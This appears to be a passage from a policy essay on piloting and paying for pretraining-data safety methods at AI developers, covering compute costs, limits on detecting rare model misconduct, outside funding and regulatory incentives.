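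Based on Beam's figures, midtraining the small models, with 3 and 6 billion active weights, would take about 160,000 chip-hours, and midtraining an extra full-size copy would take about the same. If the short version of post-training used a tenth of Beam's main reinforcement learning run, post-training two full-size copies would take about 1.4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the total is roughly $3.5m, plus post-training for the small models. That is close to the cost of the $5m pilot in the earlier worked example. Most of the money pays for post-training, so a developer should look for savings there first.

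The protocol would have rejected some methods that looked good in publications. The late versions that Tice and colleagues trained would have failed on usefulness, and OpenAI's model would have failed on safety because its behavior as an agent didn't become significantly safer. Google DeepMind's early attempts on Gemini would have failed too, perhaps before the team had spent weeks on them. These rejections would have been reasonable, given what the developers knew at the time.

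This protocol's main limitation is that it can't reliably detect changes in rare misconduct. If the ordinary model misbehaves on 1% of tasks instead of 20%, the developer would need about 4,700 tasks per model to have a good chance of noticing that the documents had halved the rate. For misconduct that happens once in 100,000 conversations, no practical number would be enough. The developer would have to introduce the change gradually and watch for problems after release, as with the rare side effect of Eprex.

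### Who pays for the pilots

A developer gains more from a method if someone else pays for the pilot, and outside funders have begun to do so. In a request for funding, Geodesic Research reported receiving about $500,000 worth of computing from the UK's AI Security Institute for the first quarter of 2026, a grant of about $125,000 from the institute, and $210,000 from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Geodesic now expects a larger grant from the foundation. The group said it was short of staff rather than computing power.

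These sums are large for a research group but small compared with what it would take to answer the question. At $2 per chip-hour, $500,000 buys about 250,000 chip-hours, slightly less than the amount needed for one filtered proxy run on the scale of Reflection's largest, with 6 billion active weights. The later grant and access to a British public supercomputer with about 5,000 chips should allow more ambitious tests.

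Geodesic Research aims to package methods so that frontier developers can adopt them, and three researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic advise it. It has no commercial stake in any method, but it was founded to study early training, so it has some interest in finding that early training matters. It publishes its data and models so that others can check its findings.

The group says it could fail if its results don't carry over to larger models or if developers never use them. Outsiders can't see a frontier developer's data or post-training, which are what a pretraining engineer worries about. An outside pilot can show that a method is worth testing, but the developer will still have to run something like stage 3 itself. A funder could help by paying for the extra computing on the developer's own model if the developer agrees to publish the result, whether or not it is favorable.

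### Rewards for adopting, and the risk of a new burden

Lower risk won't persuade a developer that expects no benefit. A developer might benefit by needing fewer safeguards at release, if filtering the pretraining data keeps its model below the threshold for dangerous ability. The developer would have to show convincingly that the model lacks that ability, which is another reason to agree on measurements.

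Regulators could add to the reward. Under the European code of practice, for example, officials could accept a passed protocol as evidence that a developer had met its duty to reduce a risk. A developer would be right to ask for the terms in writing, since drug companies got less relief from quality by design than they expected. Credit should also depend on measured results, because otherwise a developer could earn it with a filter that removes almost nothing.

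Sharing results, including failures, would help every developer. Google DeepMind's description of its unsuccessful attempts may save a competitor several weeks. Developers could also publish how much their test scores vary from run to run, which would reveal little about their data and let outsiders judge how large an effect must be to stand out from that variation. Developers have less reason to keep a safety method secret than a better recipe for coding data, although details of a filter may reveal what is in the rest of the dataset.

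All this could become more paperwork. Tice and colleagues count the difficulty of implementing a method as part of its safety tax, along with any loss of ability, and a protocol with four stages and dozens of tests would raise that tax. Each test would probably be easy to justify when proposed and hard to remove later. Pfizer gave up real-time release testing partly because taking more measurements gave it more to file. A developer could guard against this by dropping tests that haven't affected a decision in several releases and by asking for less evidence when a change is easy to undo.

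The testing burden would do the most harm if it applied only to safety methods. A new source of coding data can also change how an assistant behaves, and researchers have found that even harmless-looking fine-tuning can weaken safety training. If coding data only needs a good loss result while safety documents must pass four stages of testing, the developer will keep adding coding data and postpone the documents. Applying the same conduct tests to both would be fairer and might catch problems that safety methods didn't cause.
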